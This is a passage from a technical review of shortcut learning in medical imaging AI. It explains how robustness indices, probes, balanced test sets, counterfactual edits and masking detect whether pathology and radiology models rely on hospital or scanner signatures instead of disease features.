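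Preserved-site cross-validation corrects the estimate of a model's accuracy but does not prevent the model from learning the signatures of its training hospitals. The method can also hide a true association if only one hospital's patients show it.

### Counting neighbours

Howard's networks each learned a single task, but most pathology groups now take a foundation model, leave its weights unchanged, and train a small classifier on its representations. If those representations group patches by hospital, every classifier trained on them is exposed to the same confounder, so it makes sense to test the foundation model directly.

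The robustness index is computed from each patch's nearest neighbours, meaning the patches with the most similar representations. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) set out its current form in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*. Each neighbour falls into one of four types, shown here with made-up counts for a patch with ten neighbours.

| Type | Biological class | Medical centre | Count |
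|---|---|---|---|
| SS | Same | Same | 4 |
| SO | Same | Other | 3 |
| OS | Other | Same | 2 |
| OO | Other | Other | 1 |

SS and OO neighbours are uninformative, since an SS neighbour might be close for either reason and an OO neighbour for neither. The index therefore uses only the other two:

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

In the example, the score is 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.6. For a whole dataset, SO and OS are totals over all patches. A score of 1 means every informative neighbour shares the patch's biology but not its centre, 0 means the reverse, and 0.5 means the two kinds are equally common.

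The index is only informative if some centres supplied more than one class. If someone used TCGA's raw site codes as centres and cancer types as classes, patches with the same code would always have the same cancer type, so OS would always be 0. Any encoder with at least one SO neighbour would then get a perfect score.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* introduced the index in 2025 with a different formula, which divides the number of neighbours of the same class by the number from the same centre:

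R = (SS + SO) / (SS + OS)

For the same ten neighbours this gives 7/6, or 1.17. A score of 1 now marks a tie, and there is no upper limit. The SS neighbours count in both the numerator and the denominator, which pulls the result towards 1. With 40 of them instead of 4, R would drop to 43/42, or 1.02, while RI would stay at 0.6. One score therefore cannot be converted into the other without the underlying counts. A score of 0.93 is excellent on the newer scale, but on the older one it means that the centre outweighs the biology. Both scores are in use. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) also uses the ratio, with 25 neighbours instead of the original 50.

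### Ten foundation models and their errors

Edwin de Jong, Eric Marcus and Jonas Teuwen made the original measurements on 2,000 patches from TCGA, covering five cancers and five institutions. Of the ten foundation models they tested, only Virchow2 scored above 1 on the ratio scale, at 1.2. UNI2-h and Virchow scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. A simple classifier trained on the models' representations distinguished the five institutions with 93% to 99% accuracy, but the five cancer types with only 69% to 83%.

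They then traced individual errors using a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each patch the most common class among its neighbours, and identified the neighbours that led to each wrong answer. All five institutions had supplied breast and colon cancer slides, so by chance about a fifth of these neighbours would have come from the patch's own institution. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. These neighbours couldn't have come from the patch's own slide, because all patches on a slide share the correct cancer type. Breast tumours were being mistaken for colon tumours largely because the same laboratory had prepared both.

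The institution may also mislead trained classifiers, although they could learn to ignore the numbers that encode it. De Jong and his co-authors found that patches the nearest-neighbour method misclassified because of the institution were also harder for logistic regression, a standard trained classifier. This is weaker evidence, since some patches may be difficult for any method. They also found that the models that predicted cancer type most accurately tended to predict the institution most accurately, and suspected that information about the institution was helping with the diagnosis.

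### PathoROB

The larger follow-up is PathoROB, a public benchmark that Kömen, de Jong and colleagues first described in a 2025 preprint, *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*. The journal version, published in Nature Communications in June 2026, tests 20 foundation models on four datasets with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where part of the team works, puts the total at around 100,000 patches. The team selected patches to balance classes and centres, so any grouping by centre comes from the encoder and not from a link between class and centre in the test data.

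None of the 20 models was fully robust to differences between centres. Classifiers trained on their representations identified the centre with 88% to 98% accuracy. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that the robustness index in the preprint ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. This means that slightly more than half of the informative neighbours reflected the centre rather than the biology in the worst model, and about an eighth did in the best.

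In that version, the correlation between robustness and the amount of training data was 0.692. BIFOLD also says that larger models with more diverse data perform better, as do vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. But these models differ in many other ways, and more data alone is not enough. Phikon-v2 scored lower than Phikon in de Jong's tests, although it was trained on 460 million patches and Phikon on 40 million.

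*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* describes a classifier that had learned to associate a hospital's signature with healthy tissue and labelled a plainly malignant patch from that hospital as normal with high confidence. The paper also covers predictions for whole slides, searches for similar cases and clustering, and concludes that representations containing such signatures can cause major diagnostic errors.

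Kömen and colleagues tried to repair the models without retraining them. They used stain normalisation to change the images before they reach the encoder, and batch correction to adjust the representations afterwards so that those from different centres overlap. BIFOLD reports that such repairs substantially reduced the risk of errors, but Ebbert and Della Corte note that even the two together did not eliminate the loss of performance across centres. De Jong and his co-authors had predicted this. They argued that the directions in a representation that encode the centre probably overlap with those that encode biology, so removing all of one would damage the other. Fine-tuning the encoder itself may work better. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) applies this approach to ten models, and *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness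 and downstream performance* (2026) reports gains of 0.048 to 0.366 in the index, towards about 0.9.

PathoROB's creators have a commercial interest in the results. Some work at Aignostics, which claims, based partly on this benchmark, that its own model, *Atlas 2* (2026), is the most robust model tested. Grisi and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center independently reran the benchmark on 20 encoders, but not on Atlas 2.

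### How much the index can tell

Grisi's team confirmed the main finding but found a flaw in the index. On Camelyon, a dataset for detecting breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes, only 10% to 46% of patches, depending on the encoder, had an informative neighbour among their 11 nearest and so contributed to the score. Two encoders might therefore be judged on quite different patches. The first informative neighbour typically appeared at about rank 149. On the other two datasets, at least 67% of patches contributed.

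Their alternative searches outward from each patch until it finds five SO and five OS neighbours, and compares the average distances d:

margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

A patch has a positive margin when patches with the same biology from other centres are closer to it than patches with different biology from its own centre. On Camelyon, the two measures ranked the encoders almost identically, with a correlation of 0.95, so the flaw matters mainly when comparing encoders with similar scores. The margin has the advantage of giving each patch its own value. Virchow2 had the joint highest median margin, but 12.9% of its patches still had a margin of zero or below, compared with 99.3% for Hibou-L.

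In the rerun, CONCHv1.5 had a robustness index of 0.774 on Camelyon, yet a nearest-neighbour classifier could still identify the centre from its representations with 91% accuracy. A high index means that biology outweighs the centre in how the encoder arranges patches, but information about the centre can still be present. Training on pathology images does not guarantee a high index. An encoder trained on everyday photographs scored 0.561, higher than 12 of the 20 pathology encoders, although it recognised tumours slightly less well than any of them.

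To check whether the scores predict actual shortcuts, Grisi's team repeated a test from PathoROB. They trained simple classifiers on each encoder's representations, increased the correlation between centre and diagnosis in the training data from none to perfect, and measured what share of their above-chance accuracy the classifiers lost. Classifiers lost less when the encoder had a higher median margin, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across three datasets when the test images came from centres in the training data. The original index did about as well, at 0.86 to 0.92. The margin's correlations were weaker for images from new centres, at 0.64 to 0.85, because unfamiliar images can lower accuracy even without a shortcut.

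### The same slides on several scanners

A medical centre's signature reflects how it cuts, stains and scans tissue and which patients it treats, and none of these measurements can separate those effects. Scanning the same glass slides on several machines isolates the scanner's effect, because the tissue and stain stay the same.

Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, used 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital, each scanned on five scanners, two of them the same model. They tested 13 pathology encoders and one trained on everyday photographs. In one test, they took a slide's representation from one scanner and looked for the closest match among all the slides from another, which should be the same slide. Between a Grundium and a Philips scanner, it was the same slide 81.8% of the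 time with CONCHv1.5 and only 25.8% with Phikon-v2. Between the two scanners of the same model, nearly every slide matched itself with every encoder.

They then trained classifiers on TCGA breast slides to predict tumour grade and three routine markers, and applied them to the Stockholm slides. AUROC was broadly similar across scanners, except that it was consistently lower for grade on one Grundium scanner. But the predicted probabilities shifted systematically between scanners, so they were poorly calibrated, and the same probability could mean a different risk on a different scanner.

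An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose a model assigns disease probabilities of 0.85 and 0.60 to slides from two diseased patients, and 0.45 and 0.25 to slides from two healthy patients, all scanned on scanner A. On scanner B, each slide's probability is 0.20 lower.

| Patient | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased 1 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Diseased 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
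| Healthy 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Healthy 2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The AUROC is 1 on both scanners because each scanner gives every patient with disease a higher score than every healthy patient. But a hospital that uses 0.5 as the threshold for disease will miss the second patient on scanner B. If the hospital uses both scanners, the ranking will also be wrong, since that patient's 0.40 on scanner B is below a healthy patient's 0.45 on scanner A.

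Thiringer and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa to measure how well the final labels agreed across the five scanners, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Kappa ranged from about 0.4, for Phikon-v2 on the marker HER2, to 0.85, for CONCHv1.5 on the oestrogen receptor. These are large differences for identical tissue. Every slide went through every scanner, so the scanner could not have been a clue to the diagnosis, and the differences are a case of domain shift.

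In this study, the encoder trained on everyday photographs had the smallest average distance between two scans of the same slide, but only because it placed all slides close together, so the small distance didn't show robustness. The most robust encoders, including CONCH and CONCHv1.5, weren't the best at predicting the markers or the grade.

Virchow2 did well in the tests of robustness to centre differences by Kömen's and Grisi's teams, but in this comparison it was among the weakest at keeping each slide's neighbours the same across scanners. A likely reason is that the tasks differ in difficulty. Tumour and normal tissue look very different, so an encoder can separate them despite a strong scanner signal. Differences between breast cancers are subtler, so a change of scanner can more easily obscure them. It is therefore unsafe to choose an encoder for a fine-grained task based on its robustness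 index for a coarse one.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* reports more encouraging results from controlled staining and scanning experiments on soft-tissue tumours. Of the seven models tested, UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN were fairly robust to these variations, especially when the training data included a few slides with varied staining. However, the study looked at performance, which can hold up while the probabilities drift, as Thiringer's results show.

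### Signatures of single slides

Model representations differ even between slides from the same laboratory. Ebbert and Della Corte built PANDA-PLUS-Bench from nine prostate biopsies, each from a different patient and all from Radboud. Each slide contains benign tissue and tumour of Gleason patterns 3 and 4. Pathologists distinguish these two growth patterns because pattern 4 more often leads to treatment than to monitoring. A classifier using the representations of any one of seven foundation models could identify which slide a patch came from with 81% to 90% accuracy, compared with 11% by chance. Accuracy remained high even when the images were in greyscale.

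Classifiers identified the tissue type correctly for 72% to 80% of patches when they had trained on other patches from the same slide, but for only 47% to 60% when the slide was new. The gap was between 20 and 27 percentage points for every model, although Virchow2's published gap is 20.2 points and its two accuracies differ by 24.6. Judging by the benchmark's patch counts, always answering "pattern 4" would be right for about 46% of patches on an average slide, which is close to the lowest new-slide score.

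All the slides come from one institution, so these results do not measure scanner or hospital effects. With one slide per patient, a slide's signature also includes the real appearance of that patient's tumour as well as technical factors, and a classifier may do worse on a new slide because the new tumour grows differently. Tests for hospital signatures therefore need to keep patches from the same slide out of both the training and the test data at once, or the classifier may recognise the slide instead of the hospital.

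HistoEncoder, a model trained only on prostate tissue, had the strongest slide signature of the seven, at 90%, and also the highest accuracy on new slides, at 60%. It used larger patches than the others, which may have raised both figures. Still, it shows that an encoder can carry more information about where a patch came from and generalise better.

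## How can you test whether a model uses a confounder you have recorded?

If developers have recorded which scanner or hospital produced each image, they can test whether the model's representation contains that information and whether its predictions depend on it. The most common tests check only whether the representation contains it.

### Encoding and use

A model's representation can encode the scanner even if its prediction doesn't use it. In a typical classifier, the last layer multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the representation has two numbers. Disease raises both equally, while scanner A raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. If both weights are 1, the scanner's effects cancel out and the disease score doesn't change, but subtracting the second number from the first still reveals which scanner took the image. If the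 weights are 2 and 1, the prediction does use the scanner, because scanner A adds 1 to the score of every patient it scans.

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways two prediction tasks can be related. The tasks may rely on separate features, they may share features but weight them differently, as in the first case above, or they may be so closely linked that solving one largely solves the other. The model is likely to be taking a shortcut only if the tasks are related in the third way. Tests of the representation alone, such as the robustness index in pathology, can't distinguish the second from the third.

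### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier used to test what a representation contains. Developers freeze the trained encoder, replace the layer that predicts disease with a new one, train only that layer to predict the scanner, and measure its accuracy on images that weren't used to train it.

In *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification*, Souza, Winder and colleagues (2024) tested whether a disease classifier's features also contained information about scanner, centre and sex. They used 1,880 brain scans from 41 centres, 867 of them from people with Parkinson's disease. The classifier was right for 74% of the test scans. New layers trained on its frozen features identified the scanner model (out of 19) with 79% accuracy, the centre with 71% and the patient's sex with 75%. The result for sex is weaker than it looks, because 65% of the people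 in the test set were men, and the new layers recognised 92% of the men but only 45% of the women.

The team tested whether the classifier used this information with a statistical method called mediation analysis. They divided the association between a person's true and predicted diagnosis into a direct effect and an indirect effect that runs through the centre or scanner the probe had identified. For the centre, the indirect effect was as large as the direct one (1.50 and 1.49). For the scanner, it was about a third as large (0.73 and 2.00). Sex was not associated with the diagnosis in this dataset, so the team did not analyse it further.

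This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the classifier relied on acquisition conditions. The centres also recruited different people. One contributed only healthy volunteers, and a large group of centres mainly enrolled people with a recent diagnosis. If early disease is harder to see, predictions will vary between centres even if the model doesn't use information about the scanner. The probe and the disease classifier also use the same features, so their errors may be related.

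A successful probe may not even show that training taught the network anything about the scanner. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, probed three versions of a brain MRI encoder: one pretrained on brain scans, one pretrained on CT, and one with random weights. The scans came from 546 people at six sites. The score corrects for guessing:

score = (accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

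Here K is the number of sites, and accuracy is the average across sites. At the deepest layer, the two pretrained encoders scored 0.95 and 0.93 for site, and the untrained one scored 0.96. The raw image, shrunk to 12 by 12 by 12 points without being passed through a network, scored 0.95. No encoder scored above 0.41 for age, sex or autism diagnosis at any layer.

Rahbar therefore recommends repeating every probe on an untrained copy of the network and on the raw input. If the probe does as well on these as on the trained network, it has detected a property of the scans, not something the network learned. The Parkinson's results need the same comparison, although that team removed the skull and corrected uneven brightness in preprocessing, which may have made sites harder to recognise than in Rahbar's nearly raw images.

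Results for chest X-rays are similar. Glocker and colleagues probed a disease detector for patients' recorded race and could identify Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC was 0.79 for a detector trained only on White patients, 0.78 for a network trained on everyday photographs and 0.67 for a network with random weights. The network trained on photographs can't have learned to use race in diagnosis, so the same score for the disease detector is not evidence that the detector uses race.

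A failed probe isn't conclusive either, since most probes are linear and can miss information that a more flexible classifier would find.

### Comparing the probe with the disease classifier

You can better test whether a model uses a confounder by comparing the probe's weights with those of the disease layer. *DeepRepViz* (Rane, Kim and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "Con-score" that combines how well a linear probe can predict a variable from the representation with the angle between the probe's weights and the disease layer's. The score is high only if the variable is easy to predict and the weights point in similar directions. In a model that detected chronic alcohol use from brain scans, sex had a Con-score of 0.35.

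The angle can mislead when some numbers in the representation vary more than others. In the earlier example, the disease weights (1 and 1) and the scanner weights (1 and −1) are at right angles. But if the first number varies much more between patients than the second, the sum and the difference will both mostly follow the first number, so they will rise and fall together. Rane and colleagues also accepted, in response to reviewers, that a high score can't distinguish a confounder from a mediator, which is a step through which the disease itself affects the image.

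Another approach is to remove the variable from the representation and see how much accuracy the model loses. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used linear regression to predict each number in the representation from a patient characteristic, subtracted the prediction, and retrained the disease classifier on what remained. They repeated this for 24 characteristics, 10 findings and six foundation models, using 230,697 X-rays from one Boston hospital.

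| Characteristic | AUROC of the probe | Average loss of AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Kim and colleagues found that the patient characteristic that was easiest to read from the representation contributed almost nothing to the predictions. How strongly a characteristic was associated with a finding in the patients' records explained about half of the variation in the losses. How well a probe could read the characteristic explained less than one additional percentage point. A table of scanner against diagnosis may therefore be a better guide than a probe to where to look for shortcuts, although the study did not examine scanners.

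Because the removal test retrains the classifier, it measures whether a classifier needs the removed information, not whether a particular finished model uses it. If the original classifier relied on sex, the new one could compensate with other features, and the AUROC would barely change. The removal was also only linear, and a small neural network could still identify sex from the cleaned representation with an AUROC of 0.97.

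A loss doesn't necessarily indicate a shortcut. Heart failure, for example, causes fluid in the lungs, which is one of the findings the models were supposed to detect.

### Balanced and inverted test sets

A more direct test changes the mix of test images without changing the model. In a balanced test set, the share of diseased patients is the same on every scanner, so knowing the scanner doesn't help predict the diagnosis. In an inverted test set, the link between scanner and disease is the reverse of the one in the training data. Badgeley and colleagues used a balanced set in their matched hip-fracture test, and Juodelyte and colleagues used inverted sets.

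The table gives the AUROC of three models in the worked example from the start, where the scanner predicted the label correctly 90% of the time in training and a real sign of disease did so 80% of the time.

| Test set | Uses only the sign | Uses only the scanner | Uses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same link as in training | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Balanced | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Inverted | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
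| Scanner A only | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The model that uses both clues scores highest on the ordinary test but 0.30 lower on the balanced one. In the balanced set, half of the pairs of a diseased and a healthy patient come from the same scanner, and the model ranks 80% of those correctly. The other half come from different scanners, where it always ranks the patient from scanner A higher and so is right half the time, which brings the average to 0.65. The model has still learned the sign, but the sign affects its ranking only when both patients come from the same scanner.

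For the test in the last row, reporting the AUROC separately for each scanner can hide a shortcut completely. If the model adds a fixed amount to every score from scanner A, the ranking within scanner A, and therefore the AUROC, stays the same. Developers need to pool the scanners in a balanced set, or check whether healthy patients get higher scores on one scanner than on the other.

Testers can build a balanced set by discarding images or by weighting them. If 1,000 test images are split as in the training data (450 diseased and 50 healthy on scanner A, and the reverse on scanner B), discarding leaves 50 images of each kind, or 200 in all. Weighting keeps all 1,000 but counts each image from the two small groups five times and each of the others 0.56 times. By a standard approximation, the weighted result is about as precise as one from 360 equally weighted images. Weighting the images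 to form an inverted set, in which the association between scanner and disease is reversed, lowers that number to about 120. Neither method is possible if all the diseased images came from one scanner, as in many of the COVID-19 datasets.

Balancing can also show that a suspicion about a model was unfounded. Glocker and colleagues tested a chest X-ray model that wrongly labelled 23% of Black patients with abnormal X-rays as having no finding, against a target of 20%. When they resampled the test images to equalise race, age and disease rates, the figure fell to 20%, suggesting that the gap came mainly from the make-up of the test set. But for fluid around the lungs, the model still detected 72% of cases in Black patients and 78% in White patients after resampling. The balanced test showed that this gap was real but did not identify its cause.

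You can't tell from an external test why AUROC fell, because the scanners, the patients and sometimes the definition of the disease all change at once. The test can also miss a shortcut that still works at the new hospital, such as treating a portable X-ray as a sign of severe illness.

Holding out one scanner at a time is a more controlled test. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) does this with liver scans, much as preserved-site cross-validation does with hospitals. But a drop in performance on the held-out scanner could still be due to domain shift alone. A balanced set drawn from the training scanners avoids that problem, since the model has already seen images from all of them.

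A balanced set can't fully separate the effect of the scanner from the effects of variables associated with it, such as patient age. Matching on those variables too, as in the hip-fracture study, addresses this, but each additional variable leaves fewer usable images.

### Shortcut testing

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) compares many versions of a model that differ in how strongly they encode an attribute. The tests described so far compare patients, who differ in many ways. If the model's errors change with the strength of the encoding, the model is probably using the attribute.

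They add a second output layer, which predicts the attribute, to the same encoder as the disease layer. Both layers send training signals back to the encoder, and a factor λ scales the one from the attribute layer:

change to the encoder ∝ −(gradient of disease loss + λ × gradient of attribute loss)

A positive λ pushes the encoder to represent the attribute more clearly, and a negative one pushes it to discard the attribute. A λ of zero gives an ordinary disease model. The team trained 125 models, five at each of 25 values of λ.

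The main attribute they studied was the patient's age, and the first task was to detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs. For each model, they froze the encoder and trained a probe to predict age. With ordinary models, the probe was off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 6.4 years for a network trained specifically to predict age and 13.6 years for guessing the average age every time. Varying λ produced errors across most of the range between the last two figures.

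The team then measured how much each model's error rates varied with age, separately for patients with and without the disease, and calculated the rank correlation between this variation and the probe's error. A negative correlation means that models which encode age less clearly also have more similar error rates across age groups, which is a sign that age is being used as a shortcut.

| Condition and training data | Age gap between patients with and without it | Correlation | p-value |
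|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, link strengthened | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, link removed | close to 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne, original data | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.07 |

The test results changed as expected when the team changed the link between age and effusion. Training on the biased data also gave a slightly higher AUROC than training on the original data (0.901 versus 0.882), so choosing a model by AUROC alone would have favoured the one with the stronger shortcut.

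The results are also some of the best evidence that encoding a confounder is different from using it. Brown and colleagues selected models that encoded age about equally well, with probe errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age in the models trained on balanced data, compared with 47% per decade in those trained on biased data.

The acne result is less clear. Age was strongly linked to acne, the model encoded age well, and its errors varied greatly with age, but the team found no significant sign of a shortcut. The errors may vary because acne looks different in older people, or because the model saw too few older patients with it. However, the correlation for acne (−0.18) was only slightly weaker than the one that counted as a shortcut for effusion (−0.22), so the two results differ less than the conclusions suggest.

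The procedure could be used for scanners as well as age. A developer would attach a layer that predicts the scanner and measure the difference in error rates between scanners. The team also tested the procedure on race, but not on equipment, so its performance on scanners remains to be shown.

It also has drawbacks that a balanced test set does not. The developer has to train dozens of models, so a hospital that has bought a finished product can't use it. The result applies to the training method rather than to one particular model. The test doesn't measure how much accuracy the shortcut contributes, and it becomes unreliable if changing λ barely changes the encoding or if some groups are too small for stable error rates.

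### Changing the site and keeping the patient

Ideally, you would scan each patient again at another hospital on the same day and compare the model's predictions. Counterfactual methods imitate this by using a generative model to estimate what the same patient's data would have looked like under different conditions.

In *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to Parkinson's disease, using brain scans of 835 people from nine sites, 426 of whom had the disease. Instead of redrawing the scans, they used a generative model to remove the effect of site from the activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer, which are the numbers the final layer uses to make its prediction. They then measured how well the classifier performed.

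Removing site lowered the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.65, a loss of more than a third of the classifier's performance above chance. Removing sex changed it by only 0.004. These results agree with the mediation analysis by Souza and colleagues, several of whom also worked on this study. The removal test is stronger evidence because it changes the input to the decision instead of relying on correlations between outputs.

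The estimate depends on the generative model removing all of the site's effects and nothing else. If some of those effects remain in the activations, the test will underestimate the shortcut. If the generative model also removes signs of disease, the test will overestimate it, because losing those signs lowers the AUROC too. The risk of overestimation is greatest when site and disease are strongly linked, because the generative model may then treat signs of Parkinson's as features of the sites with many patients. The result for sex is only partly reassuring. It shows that the procedure doesn't damage every prediction, but removing sex put little disease information at risk if sex and diagnosis were as unrelated here as in the larger Parkinson's dataset.

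Other groups change the image itself so they can inspect the result. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) changed visible cues such as pacemakers, chest drains and ruler marks. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) edited chest X-rays and mammograms to look as if they came from a different scanner. Their generator compresses an image into hidden variables that describe the patient, replaces the scanner label, and rebuilds the image from the same variables and the new label.

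They also checked the results from generated images against results from real ones. They trained pneumonia detectors on X-rays from one manufacturer, then tested them on generated images in the style of a second manufacturer and on real images from that manufacturer. Predicted and actual changes in performance had a correlation of 0.93 across 18 comparisons, and the predicted direction was right for every combination of model and shift. The best of the usual stress tests, which sharpened the images, reached a correlation of 0.30. For mammograms, the predicted direction was right in 96% of cases, but the predicted drop in performance was too small, especially for one older scanner.

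That supports using generated images to predict how a model will perform on a new scanner. It doesn't test for shortcuts, because each detector was trained on images from a single manufacturer and couldn't have learned to use the scanner as a clue. To look for a shortcut, a developer would take a model trained on both scanners, switch the scanner in each image, and check whether the predicted probability of disease rises when the image is switched to the scanner that had more patients in training.

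### When the tests disagree

*SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package that combines more than 20 detection methods, 13 of which need only the model's representations, the diagnoses and the recorded attribute. The methods include probes, clustering, comparisons of error rates between groups, and analyses of how training proceeds. The package compares each method's score with a threshold and calculates the overall risk as the share of methods that raise an alarm.

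The team first tried 12 of the 13 methods on artificial data where any shortcut was known. Three methods reported a shortcut every time, even when there was none, and four never reported one. Requiring at least seven methods to report a shortcut eliminated the false positives. This rule detected every shortcut that separated the groups by at least half a standard deviation, but missed all those that separated them by 0.2 standard deviations.

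On real chest X-rays, between five and eight of the 13 methods raised an alarm for sex, and between five and seven did for race and age. Excluding the three methods that always raise an alarm, the counts fall to between two and five out of 10. These tests did not cover scanners or hospitals.

Probes generally detected sex but never race, while clustering and other methods flagged both. Cajas and colleagues infer from this disagreement that the representations encode race less linearly than sex. That is possible, but the evidence is weak. One of the other methods that flagged race gives constant false alarms in artificial data with 512 dimensions, and many of the encoders produce longer representations than that. The alarms for age and race were also identical within every encoder, which suggests that the thresholds discard much of the detail. Counting how many methods agree works best when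 they make independent errors and address the same question, and these methods meet neither condition.

It is more useful to ask what each test measures. The table gives the likeliest explanations for some common conflicts.

| Results | Likely explanations |
|---|---|
| A probe finds the scanner, but a balanced test set leaves the AUROC unchanged | The model encodes the scanner without using it |
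| A probe finds nothing, but a balanced set lowers the AUROC | The probe is too simple, or balancing changed something else, such as how ill the patients are |
| A balanced set lowers the AUROC, but switching the scanner in the images has no effect | The generator leaves a trace of the old scanner, or the model uses another difference between hospitals, such as age |
| Switching the scanner lowers the AUROC, but a balanced set does not | The generator damages signs of disease, or produces images unlike any in training |
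| An external test lowers the AUROC, but a balanced internal set does not | Domain shift, different patients or different labels |

If the balanced set is large enough, its result should usually count for more than a probe's, because it measures the finished model's predictions on real images. Whether the scanner itself is responsible is a separate question, best settled by scanning some patients or slides on both machines.

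## Can a confounder be found when nobody has recorded it?

Balanced test sets and probes depend on a record of which scanner or hospital produced each image, and many datasets have no such record. Hospitals store scans as DICOM files, whose headers can list the machine, its settings and the patient's age and sex. Dataset builders often delete much of the header to protect patients' privacy, or lose all of it when they convert the scans to ordinary image files. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) used 3,000 test X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi. The headers gave the patient's sex for 1,254 of them and the age for 468.

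*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis* describes tracking every possible confounder as impractical because institutions collect and label metadata so inconsistently. Image headers also don't record some confounders that the developers' own software introduces. For example, *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* reports that removing the skull from brain scans, a routine step, made networks rely more on brain volume. When headers have been kept, developers can search them for confounders automatically, as *Detection of Confounders and Potential Confounders in Computed Tomography Lung Datasets* proposes for CT.

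Researchers often call a model's reliance on shortcuts the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, reviewed 173 papers and analysed 37 of them in detail. They group detection methods by whether they examine the model, examine the data, or use measures of uncertainty or bias. They found that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them.

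### Hiding the organ

To use masking, a developer only needs to know where the disease should be visible. They black out that part of each image and test whether a model can still make the diagnosis.

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, tried this on 93,203 chest X-rays and five conditions. They trained models on full images, on images without the lungs, and on images with only the lungs. In other versions, they cut along a rectangle around the lungs, which also hides the lungs' outline.

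Removing the lungs from the images reduced the models' performance surprisingly little. Models trained and tested on the same version of the images had an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.93 for fluid around the lungs, across all versions. The lowest score for any condition was 0.74, for pneumonia with the whole rectangle missing. A simple classifier that used only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.72 for fluid and 0.60 for pneumonia, so those three facts explain only part of the result. A radiology resident who viewed a sample of the images without lungs found 2 of the 35 conditions present, one of them an enlarged heart that the mask had left in view.

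These scores show that the area outside the lungs contains clues, but a model trained on full images might not use them. Sourget and colleagues therefore also used masked images to test the models trained on full ones. For all five conditions, these models did better on images without the lungs than on images of the lungs alone. This is good evidence of a shortcut, but the comparison probably exaggerates its size. The lung mask also cuts away the heart and some of the space where fluid collects, and the models weren't trained on X-rays with large black areas.

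The clues seem to have been mostly specific to the dataset. On full X-rays from another collection, the models trained on images without lungs scored only 0.51 to 0.63, and those trained on full images did little better, at 0.56 to 0.72.

The same test gave a reassuring result for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose partly from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. On 1,345 photographs from three cameras, the AUROC was 0.78 with only the disc visible and 0.58 without it. Hiding a rectangle around the disc lowered the score to 0.44.

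But a further experiment suggested a shortcut inside the disc. Doctors look at the disc's proportions, and its overall size is not a sign of glaucoma. When the team slightly enlarged the visible window around the disc in the glaucoma images only, the model trained on discs ranked every glaucoma image above every healthy one. The larger window also uncovered a ring of retina that the model had not seen in training, so size may not be the whole explanation. Either way, the model was responding to something unrelated to the disease, which masking the disc could not have revealed.

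Masking also doesn't identify the confounder, and it is hard to apply in pathology, where the same tissue carries the stain and shows the disease.

### What heatmaps can and can't show

Heatmaps, or saliency maps, differ in how they estimate a pixel's influence on the prediction. Gradient methods calculate how much the model's score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Grad-CAM combines the patterns that a late layer of the network has detected into one coarse map. SHAP hides patches of the image in many combinations and credits each patch with its average effect on the score.

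Heatmaps can work well for finding a confounder that is a small mark in a fixed place. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a test in which every training photograph of a car had a white 5-by-5-pixel square in one corner, and no training photograph of a cat did. On test images with the square, the heatmap peaked on it 96% of the time with a gradient method and 100% with Grad-CAM.

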